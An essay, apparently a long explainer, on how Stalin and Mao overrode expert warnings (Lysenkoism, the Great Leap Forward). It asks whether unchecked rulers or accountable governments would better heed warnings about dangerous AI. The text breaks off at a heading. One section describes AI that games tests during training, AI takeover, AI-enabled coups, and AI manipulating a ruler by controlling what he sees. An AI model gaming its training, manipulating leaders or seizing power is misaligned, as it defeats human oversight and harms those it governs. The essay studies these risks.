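# Autocrats Who Overruled Experts: Lysenkoism, the Great Leap Forward and Warnings about AI

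## What does it mean for a ruler to overrule experts?

Trofim Lysenko, a young agronomist from a Ukrainian peasant family, claimed that vernalization would greatly raise yields. Farmers would chill moistened seed before sowing, so that winter varieties of grain could be sown in spring and escape the frosts that killed them. In November 1929 four Soviet specialists (two breeders, a geneticist and a plant physiologist) called the technique promising but advised, in the country's agricultural newspaper, thorough testing before farms adopted it widely. According to *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019), the authorities ignored the advice. In 1931 the state ordered immediate use. By 1935 the technique had proved far too laborious, and sometimes harmful, because treated seed germinated less well.

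Lysenko went on to lead a campaign against genetics, which Joseph Stalin and then Nikita Khrushchev backed. In China, Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward (1958–1962) to raise farm and industrial output very fast by mass mobilization. He ordered methods that specialists had warned against, and the largest famine on record followed. Both episodes bear on who is more likely to heed experts who warn that an AI system is dangerous: a leader who answers to nobody, or a government that a parliament, courts and voters can restrain.

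Two disasters are weak evidence for a general rule, especially since people remember them because they were disasters. The historian Siegelbaum cautions in *Triumph of T. D. Lysenko* that the Lysenko affair was more complicated, and its outcome less typical of the relationship between Soviet ideology and science, than its reputation suggests. The terms therefore need some care before the cases can support any conclusions.

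### Unchecked rulers and domestic checks

Domestic checks are institutions inside a country that can block, expose or reverse a leader's decision. An unchecked ruler is a leader whom no legislature, court, party body, election or free press can stop or remove in practice, even if some have the formal power to do so. In *Dictators and Leadership*, a comparison of Stalin and Mao, Gill (2019) points out that the top leaders of both men's parties formally answered to a wider elite of officials, but that this accountability soon became meaningless.

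Both terms are matters of degree, and political scientists measure them that way. The Polity IV Project's *Dataset Users' Manual*, the coding guide to a large dataset on forms of government, rates chief executives from 1 to 7 by how far "accountability groups" limit them. In Western democracies such a group is usually a legislature. It can also be the ruling party in a one-party state, a council of nobles, an independent judiciary, or the army in a country prone to coups. A leader who scores 1 faces no regular limits. He may ignore the constitution, for example, or appoint most members of any body that might restrain him and remove them when he likes. At 3 he faces real but limited restraint. At 5 a legislature or party council often changes or defeats his proposals, and at 7 these bodies have at least as much authority as he does. Fear of a coup or assassination does not count as a limit,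 so a dictator who fears his generals can still score 1.

The manual also borrows a distinction from the political scientists Harry Eckstein and Ted Gurr between leaders who must build other people's preferences into a decision and those who need only consider them. On this account, most ruling communist parties let members speak but seldom let them choose. An expert who advises an unchecked ruler is, at best, in the same position as those members.

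*Constraining Governments* (Lührmann, Marquardt and Mechkova, 2020) defines accountability as constraints on a government's use of political power, and divides it into three forms. Roughly, vertical accountability comes from voters, horizontal from other branches of the state, and diagonal from the press and civil society. A newspaper cannot veto an order to farmers, but it can sometimes stop one by printing the results of a failed crop trial.

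Stalin's and Mao's power changed over time. Gill distinguishes the *predominant* dictator, who is clearly the strongest man in the leadership but does not override all his colleagues whenever he wishes, from the *dominant* one, who ignores them at will. Stalin, in his account, was predominant from 1930 until about the end of 1934, then dominant until he died in 1953. Mao was predominant from 1949 to 1966. In Stalin's early years his colleagues fought over budgets and gave their views before he gave his, though they generally fell into line once he had spoken. Mao's colleagues also argued about policy, which he tolerated unless he thought a critic was challenging his position. Until 1958 he supervised the economy only in general terms.

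Gill's dates count against blaming absolute power alone, because they imply that Stalin was not yet all-powerful when the vernalization order was issued in 1931, and that Mao was not yet all-powerful during the Great Leap Forward. But Gill also writes that Mao held an effective veto over policy and that none of his colleagues sought to challenge his authority. That puts the Mao of 1958 near the unchecked end of the range, since the men around him could still argue with him but could not stop him. Khrushchev was further from that end. The party's Central Committee removed him from office in October 1964, which no party body ever did to Stalin.

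Restraints on a ruler can also weaken within a single reign. Boix and Svolik (2009) argue that institutions for sharing power work only while the ruler's allies can credibly threaten to rebel, and that rulers abandon them once the balance of power shifts markedly in their favor. Stalin's early years seem to fit this pattern. The Politburo, the party's top committee, met much less often in 1933 and 1934 than before, and important decisions moved to small meetings in Stalin's office, which his colleagues had no automatic right to attend.

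### Dismissed warnings, unsound favourites and false reports

A dismissed warning occurs when a leader hears from experts that a policy will do harm and proceeds anyway. A favoured unsound approach is a method that a leader promotes and protects from criticism, although it has failed proper tests or never been put through them. People often confuse both with false reports, in which officials claim success and the ruler neither sees the harm nor receives a warning.

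The four specialists had not predicted harm before the order of 1931. They had said, in effect, that nobody knew yet, and had asked for trials. There were grounds for doubt, since earlier work on chilled seed in the United States, Russia and Germany had found no gain in yields. The case therefore fits the description of a dismissed warning only loosely, but it closely fits that of a favoured unsound approach, because the state skipped the tests. There were also false reports, and Borinskaya and colleagues describe the achievements that Lysenko announced as often imaginary.

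One policy can suffer from all of these failures, and each makes the others worse. Once a ruler protects a method, the people who apply it have good reason to report that it works. The more they fear him, the less he can trust their reports. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this problem the dictator's dilemma.

The failures should still be distinguished because they need different remedies. Honest statistics or a trusted inspector might help a ruler who does not know what is happening. They would not stop a ruler who knows and goes ahead anyway, so someone must be able to block the decision. An unsound approach that the ruler favours survives until critics can publish the results of failed trials without losing their jobs or suffering worse punishment.

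Technical questions also differ from choices of values. A field trial can show whether chilled seed yields more wheat, but agronomists have no special authority over who should bear the cost of building up industry. Procurement, the compulsory delivery of grain by farmers to the state, involves both. An expert can estimate how much grain a district will harvest and how much its people need to stay alive, but he can't determine from his expertise how much hunger the state may justifiably inflict for the sake of its steelworks. A ruler who believes an accurate forecast of starvation and goes ahead anyway has understood the farming correctly but made a terrible choice of values.

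Rulers can also treat a technical question, such as whether genes exist, as if it were political. In October 1947 Lysenko wrote to Stalin that genetics served reactionary purposes such as eugenics and racism. Stalin answered within days that "Michurin's concept" was the only scientific one in biology. Lysenko had borrowed the name of Ivan Michurin, a famous plant breeder, for his own doctrine.

Some decisions involve both facts and values. The Soviet Union of the early 1930s was short of food. Geneticists promised new crop varieties in four to five years, and Lysenko promised them in two to three. How long a hungry country should wait for evidence is partly a question of values, and betting on Lysenko was not absurd on its face. But this defence of the 1931 order is weaker because the specialists had told the state to find out whether vernalization worked first, not to drop it.

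### The two cases in outline

The main Soviet events, largely as Borinskaya and colleagues give them, are these:

- **1928–1930:** Stalin begins rapid industrialization and forces peasants into collective farms. Agriculture falls into crisis.
- **November 1929:** Specialists advise thorough tests of vernalization.
- **1931:** The state orders its immediate use.
- **1932–1933:** Crops fail, and about 6 million people die in a famine.
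- **1935:** Nikolai Vavilov, a leading geneticist, loses the presidency of the Lenin Academy of Agricultural Sciences. Lysenko takes the post in 1938.
- **1936–1938:** During the Great Purge the state shoots 12 of the academy's 52 full members on false charges.
- **1940–1943:** The police arrest Vavilov, who dies of starvation in prison.
- **August 1948:** With Stalin's approval, a session of the academy condemns genetics. Lysenkoism becomes official: the doctrine that genes do not exist and that plants pass on traits acquired from their environment, together with the political campaign that imposed it.
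- **1953:** Stalin dies. Khrushchev takes power and in time backs Lysenko too.
- **1955:** More than 300 scientists sign a letter to the party leadership against Lysenko's domination of biology. The authorities later remove him as the academy's president, but he stays on as Khrushchev's adviser.
- **October 1964:** The Central Committee removes Khrushchev. Lysenko loses the government's support, and genetics returns to teaching and research.

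For China the list is shorter, and Gill supplies most of the politics:

- **1949:** The Communist Party takes power under Mao.
- **1956:** The party drops the reference to Mao's "thought" from its constitution. The state rehabilitates genetics, after some years in which it had followed the Soviet line.
- **1958:** Mao, who stops attending Politburo meetings in January, takes a direct hand in the economy and launches the Great Leap Forward.
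- **1959:** Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, criticizes the Leap. Mao treats this as an attack on his position and removes him. In the same year Mao moves to what the party called the "second line" of leadership, with general oversight instead of daily decisions.
- **1959–1961:** The worst years of the famine.
- **1962:** The campaign ends.

### Misaligned AI, and two claims about who would handle it better

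A misaligned AI pursues aims its developers or owners did not intend. Developers train a modern system by rewarding some behaviour and discouraging other behaviour, rather than by writing down its aims line by line, and what it learns may only resemble what they wanted. A system rewarded for passing tests, for example, may learn to pass them by any means available without learning to do the work.

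An AI takeover is an outcome in which misaligned AI systems gain control, over more than just weapons, that humans cannot take back. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales uses "power" to mean roughly anything that helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of goal, such as money or command of computing and energy technology.

Two related dangers are easily confused with AI takeover. One is that people who control obedient AI systems might use them to seize power. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that some of the same dynamics could help either AI systems or their owners take power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes the other, a slower process in which AI replaces human labour and thought in the economy, culture and the state until people have little influence left, without any abrupt seizure of power.

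The failures of the 1930s and 1950s have clear counterparts in AI. A leader might hear that a system is unsafe and deploy it anyway. He might adopt a technique he favors for keeping AI under control and punish the engineers who show that it fails. Or the engineers might tell him that a system is safe when it isn't. How likely a given system is to be misaligned is a hard technical question, but deciding how much risk to take, and for whose benefit, is a choice of values.

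One argument is that an unchecked ruler could respond to such warnings more cautiously than competing developers, who have reason to hurry and neglect safety work. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers this argument for a merger of Western efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work. A single project would have no Western competitor. If the merger also lengthened the American lead over China, the project would have more time to slow down or pause at the most dangerous stage, between human-level AI and systems far beyond it.

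Forethought, a research organization, doubts that merging a country's AI projects would work as well as hoped. China might speed up its own AI development in response. A government that had merged its projects to beat China might find it politically harder to pause, and fewer outsiders would have both the skill and the motive to expose malpractice. Forethought's very tentative best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

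The case for a single project does not easily extend to a single ruler, because having no rivals is different from having no checks. The Soviet state of 1931 had no domestic competitor in farming and still would not wait for a field trial. One could reply that hunger and his own timetable put Stalin under pressure that a ruler with a secure lead in AI would not face. That may be true, but then the reason for patience would be the secure lead, which a government with domestic checks could also have.

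The opposing claim is that an unchecked ruler would repeat the errors of Stalin and Mao, with nobody able to correct him. In Spotmedia's interview *AI is not all good news for dictators*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that dictatorships are far more vulnerable than democracies to takeover by algorithms. An AI that learned to manipulate an American president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors and the media. SuperSummary's *Nexus*, a study guide to Harari's book of that name, quotes him calling dictators "the weakest spot in humanity's anti-AI shield". He argues that whoever controls what a ruler sees may end up controlling the ruler, as subordinates have done before. Lysenkoism, however, could recur without a scheming AI if a ruler favoured one method and its critics were too frightened to object.

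The longer a ruler stays in power, the longer a mistake can persist. Soviet genetics recovered because Stalin died and his successor fell from power. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* observes that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, and argues that AI systems loyal to one person could end that dependence. An 80,000 Hours article on totalitarian rule that never ends says that war, resistance and the death of the dictator have brought down totalitarian regimes in the past, and suggests that advanced AI might help a regime survive all three. It puts the chance of such endless rule below 1 per cent, based on what it calls a highly simplified calculation.

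## How did Lysenko's biology become Soviet doctrine, and what did it cost?

Winter wheat does not flower until it has spent some weeks in the cold. Farmers sow it in autumn and the seedlings stay in the ground over winter, when a severe frost can kill the whole field. Vernalization is sound plant physiology. It chills the seed before sowing, just as it starts to sprout, so plants sown in spring set grain the same summer. The treatment shortens the growing period, so a crop can sometimes ripen where the summer would otherwise be too short.

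After Lysenko graduated from an agricultural institute in Kiev in 1925, he went to an experimental station in Azerbaijan to find beans that farmers could sow in winter and feed to animals in early spring. There he varied the temperature of seeds and seedlings and found that he could change the timing of their development (deJong-Lambert and Krementsov, 2017, *The Lysenko Controversy as a Global Phenomenon, Volume 1*). He concluded that a plant passes through distinct phases and needs a particular temperature to complete each one.

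He then made two claims that went well beyond this. One was that vernalization would greatly raise yields. Spring sowing saves a crop that frost would have killed, which helps a lot in a district with brutal winters but very little in a mild one. It also takes extra labour, and some of the seed may fail to sprout. Only trials could show whether the gain outweighed these drawbacks, and many were needed because yields vary from plot to plot with soil and weather, even when farmers treat all the seed alike. But Lysenko rejected statistics, even though, as Borinskaya and colleagues point out, the head of his station in Azerbaijan was a prominent specialist in agricultural statistics. Without statistics, he had no reliable way to tell whether a high yield came from the method or the field.

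Lysenko's other claim was that chilling changed the plant's heredity, so that winter wheat could turn into spring wheat and pass the change on to its descendants. Geneticists already knew this was false. The seed of a vernalized winter plant grows into another winter plant, which needs its own spell of cold. August Weismann had argued in the nineteenth century that what happens to a parent's body has little effect on the hereditary material it passes on, and Thomas Hunt Morgan's laboratory in the United States had since located that material on the chromosomes. Lysenko preferred an older idea, usually credited to the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, that organisms inherit traits their parents acquired during their lives. He and Isaak Prezent, a Marxist philosopher who joined him in the early 1930s, built this idea into a doctrine that breeders could "retrain" plants by changing their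 surroundings.

If this had been true, it would have been extremely useful, because retraining would have skipped most of the work of breeding a new variety. A breeder who crosses two wheats gets mixed offspring and must select among them, at about one generation a year, until the line breeds true. Trials in several districts then take more years.

### What the state wanted in 1931

Scientists gave Lysenko some of his early standing. Vavilov praised his experiments at an international genetics congress in Ithaca, New York, in 1932. Vavilov had collected crops from around the world, many of which were hard to cross because they flowered at different times. Vernalization offered a way to make them flower together, which would be useful to him whether or not it raised yields on farms.

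Agricultural officials, first in Ukraine, wanted a farming technique, and they promoted Lysenko's across the country for wheat, beans, potatoes and cotton. In a chapter of deJong-Lambert and Krementsov's edited volume, the historian Lukas Joos challenges the common view that the Soviet press made Lysenko famous. He argues that newspapers repeated what officials at the Ukrainian agriculture ministry told them, and that those officials had their own motives for backing Lysenko.

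The state's demands soon went beyond what breeders thought possible. In the chapter *Stalin och Lysenko*, Medvedev (2003), a biologist who spent decades documenting the affair, describes a decree of August 1931 on plant breeding and seed. It gave farms throughout the country two years to replace low-yielding crops with better varieties. Wheat was to replace rye in the north and east, and it had to be productive, rich in protein and resistant to cold, drought and disease. The decree also cut the time for producing a new variety from 10–12 years to four or five. According to Soyfer (2001), leading breeders protested that they needed at least 12. Lysenko claimed he could produce new wheat and cotton varieties in two and a half.

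The geneticists promised results in four to five years, the deadline set by the decree, while Lysenko promised them in two to three. Given the figures above, geneticists who accepted that deadline had probably already given up their professional estimate for one the state would accept. They were then competing with Lysenko on speed, and he could always promise faster results. In Soyfer's reading, Lysenko saw that he could claim to meet the decree if he rejected genetics altogether, because genetics implied the long wait.

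When the famine of 1932–1933 followed, Lysenko was running a laboratory in Odessa and had no authority over Soviet farming. Borinskaya and colleagues trace the famine to collectivization, grain seizures, drought and crop failure. It affected Lysenko's career more than he affected the famine. Afterward, the commissar for agriculture told Vavilov to give Lysenko's work full assistance, and Vavilov did so in good faith.

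By 1935 vernalization had failed on the farms. Lysenko blamed enemies, which appealed to Stalin, who was beginning a campaign of terror against his own enemies. That same year Lysenko joined both the agricultural academy and the Central Executive Committee, nominally the highest body of the state. Vernalization had already failed when he received these rewards, so ignorance of the results can't fully explain them.

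### The purge and the arrest of Vavilov

Geneticists fought back in public. In December 1936 the agricultural academy held a week-long debate, in which Vavilov and others, including the American geneticist Hermann Muller, who was then working in Moscow, showed the flaws in Lysenko's theories and experimental methods. Lysenko's side called genetics foreign, bourgeois and fascist, and stressed its past links with eugenics. The geneticists gained research funding but lost standing with officials. In October 1939 party philosophers judged a second debate. They rebuked Lysenko for using his administrative powers against opponents but endorsed his complaint that genetics was impractical and anti-Darwinian.

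The worst of the Great Purge came between the two debates. Lysenko publicly accused geneticists, including Vavilov, of obstructing him. In April 1937 he complained to the academy's leaders that they supported his work poorly, and soon afterwards the state shot the academy's president, Aleksandr Muralov, and his two deputies. They were among the 12 academicians it shot during the purge, nearly a quarter of the full membership. The police also arrested Nikolai Tulaikov, one of the four specialists who had asked for tests of vernalization in 1929, and he did not survive.

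These deaths cannot all be blamed on the quarrel over heredity. The charges were false, and *Anti-science kills* recounts that the purge also struck fields in which Lysenko had no part, such as astrophysics. Nobody has an exact count of the geneticists and agronomists who died. But Lysenko denounced people at a time when being denounced could get a person killed, and he took over the presidency in 1938, the year after Muralov's fall.

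The link is more direct with Vavilov. In June 1939 Prezent and Lysenko complained to the head of the government, Viacheslav Molotov, that Vavilov's public remarks were anti-Soviet and that he was spreading the impression that the state persecuted science. Borinskaya and colleagues hold that this complaint prompted his arrest. According to Medvedev, officials staged the arrest carefully. The Politburo had twice discussed the accusations without reaching a decision. In July 1940 the agriculture commissar ordered Vavilov to western Ukraine to collect plants, and once he had left, the police chief Lavrentii Beria asked Molotov for permission to arrest him. Neither Stalin nor Lysenko signed any of the papers. A court sentenced Vavilov to death, but the sentence was later commuted to twenty years. He starved to death in prison in January 1943, around the time the Royal Society in London made him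 a member.

Vavilov had directed one of the largest scientific enterprises of its day. When the British geneticist William Bateson visited in 1925, he found 400 research stations and around 20,000 workers, according to *Human genetics in troubled times and places*. After Vavilov's arrest, Lysenko took charge of the Institute of Genetics, and an ally of his took over the Institute of Plant Industry, the centre of Vavilov's network. At that institute alone, at least 10 leading researchers were shot or died in prison after being arrested. Another 12 spent years in prison or exile, and the new director dismissed more than 26.

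Even so, Lysenkoism was not yet doctrine. Schools and universities kept teaching genetics, and biologists kept criticizing Lysenko in print, until Stalin personally intervened.

### The geneticists' recovery and Stalin's wheat

The war helped the geneticists because the Soviet Union needed the goodwill of Britain and the United States and encouraged its scientists to write to colleagues there. Krementsov (1996), in *A "Second Front" in Soviet Genetics*, shows how geneticists exploited this. In 1945 they asked Western colleagues for support against Lysenko, and about fifty articles on Soviet genetics appeared in journals such as *Science* and *Nature*. Theodosius Dobzhansky, a Russian geneticist who had settled in America, translated Lysenko's main treatise so that others could judge it. The botanist Eric Ashby, who had spent a year in Moscow and seen the experiments, concluded that they had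 so far proved nothing. Soviet officials took notice, and the Academy of Sciences elected the geneticist Nikolai Dubinin, who planned a new genetics institute, despite Lysenko's loud objections.

By the summer of 1947, however, the Soviet Union and its wartime allies had become adversaries, and friendships in the West counted against Soviet scientists. Lysenko's side used such friendships to discredit Dubinin and Anton Zhebrak, the plant geneticist who had led the appeal abroad. Another famine had also killed about 2 million people after the war, and the leadership needed an explanation and a remedy.

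Stalin believed he had found the remedy himself. In 1946 he received sheaves of branched wheat from Georgia, whose ears fork and carry many more grains than usual. On 30 December he summoned Lysenko to the Kremlin and gave him seed to try.

Branched wheat has bigger ears than ordinary wheat, but fewer of them per hectare because it needs rich soil and wide spacing. Farmers who sowed it as densely as ordinary wheat got poor results, and its flour contained too little gluten for bread. Lysenko knew that earlier attempts to bring the crop into Soviet farming had failed, but he promised to overcome the problem in two or three years by retraining the plant.

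According to Borinskaya and colleagues, Lysenko promised Stalin a yield of 15,000 kg per hectare. Soviet wheat then usually gave 700 to 800 kg, and about 2,000 kg under exceptionally good conditions, so he was promising 19 to 21 times the usual yield and seven and a half times the best. Medvedev puts the promise lower, at 10,000 kg, to be reached in 1948, with 100,000 hectares under the crop by 1951. Even from those figures, a minister could have seen that something was wrong, because the land would have had to produce 1 million tonnes of grain, where ordinary wheat would have given 70,000 to 80,000.

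Besides the arithmetic, Stalin had trial results. Lysenko reported them to him on 27 October 1947, in the same letter in which he asked for help against the geneticists. At the Odessa institute the new wheat had yielded 500 kg per hectare, half the regional average. At Omsk in Siberia, frost had destroyed the whole crop. Plots at Lysenko's own station near Moscow had yielded between 400 and 3,000 kg per hectare in the same season, a range wide enough to make statistics necessary.

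Lysenko had reported the failure more or less honestly, and Stalin supplied excuses for the method in a friendly reply. His advice on farming was fairly sensible. He wrote that a southern wheat needed sun and moisture, that Odessa was too dry and Moscow too dark, and that Lysenko should try near Kiev or in western Ukraine. In the same letter, he promised the government's support and endorsed "Michurin's concept". Within a month he had sent Lysenko's report to the whole Politburo. The larger sowing of 1948 also failed, and the newspapers did not mention it.

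### How Stalin settled the question in 1948

The last serious challenge came from inside the party. On 10 April 1948 Yuri Zhdanov, a 29-year-old chemist who headed the science section of the Central Committee, lectured regional party officials on problems in Darwinism. He criticized Lysenko for trying to suppress other approaches to biology, and stressed that he spoke only for himself. Few people in the country were better protected, because his father, Andrei Zhdanov, ranked second to Stalin in the party and Stalin was fond of Yuri.

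Lysenko obtained the text and complained to Stalin on 17 April. After a month without an answer, he wrote to the agriculture minister and resigned as president of the academy. The minister had no power to accept the resignation because the post was on the party's list of appointments, and the matter went to the Politburo. Dmitrii Shepilov, the official who had approved the lecture, recalled in his memoirs that Stalin quietly told the meeting that someone had to be punished as an example, and that the party must support Lysenko and crush "our own Morganists". Shepilov wrote long afterwards and had reason to present himself as a brave opponent of Lysenko, but the diary of another official, Viacheslav Malyshev, records Stalin making much the same point on 31 May. Stalin said that there was no room in the party for personal opinions, and that although Lysenko had faults and needed controlling,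 it would be a mistake to destroy him as a scientist. Siegelbaum also relates that the younger Zhdanov wrote a letter of repentance.

Andrei Zhdanov prepared a party resolution on biology for approval at a closed meeting. Stalin rejected the plan. He wanted Lysenko himself to give the report at a scientific conference, so that the ruling would look like a scientific judgement. Stalin also edited the 49-page text. Historians who found his copy in the archives in the early 1990s discovered that he had made it less ideological. He struck out a section on the false foundations of "bourgeois" biology and changed "bourgeois genetics" to "reactionary genetics". Beside Lysenko's claim that all science is based on class, he wrote "Ha, ha, ha" and asked what about mathematics, and Darwin. But he also added a sentence saying that in the disputes of the early twentieth century, Lamarck's followers had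 been closer to the truth than Weismann's.

On the night of 27 July, Stalin spent about an hour going through the changes with Lysenko. He told Lysenko to inform the conference that the Central Committee had read and approved the report, though according to Medvedev it had not done so.

The session opened on 31 July with about 700 people in the hall and 35 newly appointed members in the academy. Lysenko's speech filled the first day, and the delegates spent the second at his experimental station, admiring the branched wheat. Eight of the 56 speakers in the debate defended genetics, and they asked for little more than permission to continue their work. Zhebrak and a colleague warned that a ban would damage agriculture. The physiologist Boris Zavadovskii pointed out that valuable wheat and rye bred by geneticists already covered millions of hectares. Joseph Rapoport, who used chemicals to produce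 mutations, told the delegates that biologists were close to understanding what genes are; the structure of DNA was discovered five years later.

Some of the eight still thought the party would not rule on a scientific question until they heard Lysenko's closing remarks. Lysenko said that a note had asked what the Central Committee thought of his report, and he answered that it had "examined my report and approved it" (*Lysenko on the Situation in Biological Science*, 1948). The transcript records a standing ovation. Three of the eight recanted at once and four later. Rapoport refused, and the party expelled him. He could not return to science for ten years.

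The dismissals began within days. On 23 August the minister of higher education ordered universities to remove everyone who had actively fought Lysenko's followers. That autumn 127 teachers lost their posts, including 66 professors. Vladimir Strunnikov, who headed an Academy of Sciences commission on the history of Soviet genetics, put the total of those dismissed, demoted or stripped of leading positions at several thousand. Officials withdrew textbooks and destroyed them, along with the mutant strains that laboratories depended on. At least three biologists killed themselves. Vavilov's brother Sergei, a physicist and president of the Academy of Sciences, publicly accepted Lysenko's ideas and wrote in his diary that everything was "so sad and shameful". His compromise let the academy conduct its own purge, and it lost fewer people than the universities did.

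The method also spread to other sciences, as party officials looked for a single authority in each. In 1950, special sessions celebrated a biologist who claimed to have watched cells form out of unstructured matter and another who said that viruses turn into bacteria. There was no such session for physics because the state needed the atomic bomb.

### Why the error outlived Stalin

Stalin seems to have had doubts about Lysenko near the end of his life, before he died in March 1953. People reported Lysenko's failures to him, and in 1951 Prezent lost all his posts and his party membership. In 1952 Stalin allowed a botanical journal to publish an attack on Lysenko's theory of species. He supposedly remarked that Lysenko should be made to love criticism, though the quotation is doubtful.

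Khrushchev might have finished what Stalin had started, but he accepted Lysenko's promise of large increases in yields. Medvedev thinks that Stalin backed Lysenko because he was a convinced Lamarckian, whereas Khrushchev was impulsive, and believed for instance that farmers could grow maize near Arkhangelsk, close to the Arctic Circle. On this view, Lysenko could persuade a leader without any hypnotic gift by finding out what the leader hoped was true and producing evidence for it, often by falsifying his own experiments.

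Criticism became safer after 1953. Journals opened a debate on Lysenko's theory of species with the Central Committee's approval, and many scientists and farm workers who had tried his techniques sent in letters. Three biologists drafted the 1955 letter against him, and more than 300 scientists signed it. Some of them had no special knowledge of wheat, but the government relied heavily on their work. They included the physicists Lev Landau, Igor Tamm and Vitaly Ginzburg, all later Nobel laureates, and leading figures in the nuclear and space programmes such as Yulii Khariton and Mstislav Keldysh.

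The letter only partly succeeded. Lysenko lost the academy's presidency, but attacking him was still dangerous because he advised Khrushchev. Geneticists found places to work where he had the least influence. In 1956 and 1957, genetics laboratories opened inside physics institutes, and the Academy of Sciences founded an institute of cytology and genetics at Novosibirsk in Siberia. In 1963, Mikhail Lobashev published the first genetics textbook since the 1948 session.

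Geneticists could not work openly again until Khrushchev fell from power in October 1964, about thirty years after vernalization had failed. Even then, many of Lysenko's followers kept their jobs. Pavel Lobanov, who had chaired the 1948 session, was president of the agricultural academy from 1965 to 1978. An unspoken ban on criticizing Lysenko lasted until the mid-1980s.

### What it cost

The damage to Soviet science is easy to document from lists of the dead, dismissal orders and gaps in the curriculum. For sixteen years after the 1948 session, Soviet universities mostly taught ideas that were at best half a century old, while biologists elsewhere worked out the structure of DNA and founded molecular biology. Students trained in those years went on to teach others, so the effects lasted well beyond 1964. The Soviet Union also failed to use discoveries its own scientists had made. In the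 1930s the geneticist Alexander Serebrovsky worked out how to control insect pests by releasing insects with rearranged chromosomes, so that interbreeding would eliminate the pest population. According to *Lysenko and the Screwworm Fly*, the Soviet Union ignored his proposal, and related methods succeeded elsewhere decades later.

Borinskaya and colleagues call Lysenko's farm practices detrimental, and few would disagree, but they don't estimate how much grain the country lost. To calculate the loss, a historian would need to know how much land farms really sowed by his methods, what that land yielded, and what it would have yielded otherwise. The first two numbers come from people who had good reason to report success. The third requires estimating how much Soviet farms would have produced without Lysenko but still with collective farming, grain seizures and war.

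Some of the damage must have been modest, since the branched wheat never got far beyond trials. Stalin's plan of October 1948 to plant belts of forest across the southern steppe was a larger undertaking. It rested partly on the hope that oaks grown from seed would adapt to dry, salty ground, and it took labour from villages that the war had left with almost no young, healthy men. But the forests were Stalin's own project, and planting stopped after he died. Even a successful belt would have taken 25 to 30 years to affect a harvest.

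The larger loss, if there was one, probably came from good varieties that nobody bred. But Pavel Luk'ianenko, for one, kept breeding good ones. He had studied under Vavilov and used genetic methods to produce a high-yielding wheat that resisted rust, a fungal disease. At the 1948 session he declared that his work rested on Michurin's biology, and then he went on using the same methods. The historian Mark Tauger credits him with the high-yielding, short-stemmed wheats that began a Soviet "green revolution", and deJong-Lambert and Krementsov take his case as evidence that the campaign against genetics was less thorough than historians had supposed. The varieties that Zavadovskii had mentioned also stayed in cultivation, regardless of what the academy had resolved.

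So harvests suffered less than one would expect under the official doctrine, but this also made the evidence harder to interpret. Every good crop that a secret geneticist produced under Lysenko's slogans was publicly credited to Lysenko, so an official who compared results in good faith could have concluded that the doctrine worked.

### Why it happened

Historians disagree about why this happened. David Joravsky, whose *The Lysenko Affair* appeared in 1970, attributes it mainly to the crisis in farming and to political bosses who demanded practical results and trusted their own judgement of what was practical. He finds little connection between Marxist theory and Lamarck's idea of heredity. Soyfer and Medvedev give a larger role to dictatorship. Krementsov objects that such accounts treat the affair as purely domestic and scientists as passive. He argues that rival groups of scientists used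 every turn in foreign policy to win over the party apparatus, and that the geneticists did this as keenly as Lysenko and were ahead for a while in 1945 and 1946.

Nils Roll-Hansen, in *The Lysenko Effect*, goes furthest in playing down Stalin's despotism. The Soviet Union was the first country to make large-scale support for science government policy, with agriculture as the showpiece, and it expected visible benefits in return. He argues that under this pressure scientists and officials drifted into wishful thinking, and Lysenko offered them what they hoped for. Turney, reviewing the book in *Why dogma into science won't go*, admires the research but suspects that planning science turns into policing thought only under rather special conditions.

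These explanations fit different years, so they conflict less than they seem to. Roll-Hansen and Joravsky account well for the early 1930s, when Lysenko's backers were ministry officials and respected scientists, and a hungry country was looking for shortcuts. The historian Olga Elina compares Lysenko with two men named Demchinsky, who had earlier promoted a rather similar new way of growing cereals as a cure for Russia's food shortages. Russia turned their method down, and she suggests that one difference was how the scientific community responded. But people normally give up wishful thinking when the crop fails, so it does not explain why Lysenko rose after 1935, or why a Politburo member's son had to apologize for criticizing him.

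The evidence suggests that Stalin decided the outcome in 1948. He overruled the party's own science officials, chose the speaker and the setting, corrected the speech and invented the Central Committee's approval. The rivalries Krementsov describes explain the timing, and Medvedev adds that Georgii Malenkov used the affair to push aside his competitor Andrei Zhdanov. But these rivalries don't explain why the better-qualified side lost. Stalin was not simply applying Marxism, since he laughed at the idea of class-based science. He did believe in the inheritance of acquired traits, however, and had said so in print as early as 1906. He tended lemon trees in a greenhouse near Moscow and pressed slices on his visitors to prove that lemons could grow there.

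After 1948, nearly all communist states required schools to teach Lysenko's biology, including China for a time. But in East Germany almost no researchers supported it, and Hungarians were criticizing it openly by 1953, eleven years before Khrushchev fell. This suggests that communist rule alone does not explain why the doctrine lasted so long in the Soviet Union, where two successive leaders personally wanted it to be true.

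Lysenko has found defenders again in Russia since the early 2000s. Pyotr Kononkov, a vegetable grower, published a book in 2014, with support from a Ministry of Culture programme, that credits Lysenko with saving the country from famine and calls geneticists national traitors. Lev Zhivotovsky, of the Institute of General Genetics in Moscow, makes a more careful case in *Unknown Lysenko* (2014). He discusses Lysenko's mistakes as well as his achievements and ranks him among the founders of the study of plant development in Russia. This has some basis, since Lysenko's early work on temperature was real. Zhivotovsky also calls him a pioneer of epigenetics, the study of changes in how genes work that leave the DNA sequence unchanged. Plants do retain a kind of chemical memory of winter, but as far as biologists know they normally erase it before the next generation, which is why a farmer has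 to chill the seed again every year. Borinskaya and colleagues, who accuse Zhivotovsky of distorting his quotations, point out that the writers of the pro-Lysenko books all learned their biology from textbooks by Lysenko's followers.

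## Which technical orders did Mao give in 1958, and who objected?

In 1958 Mao told China's roughly 650 million people to plant crops closer together, plough far deeper than usual, make steel in back yards and wipe out sparrows. Specialists had good reasons to doubt all four orders. Their objections to killing sparrows are the best documented, because biologists kept raising them until Mao gave way in 1960. Much less is recorded of what experts said about the other three orders, probably in part because people who spoke up in 1957 were punished.

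### What it cost to object

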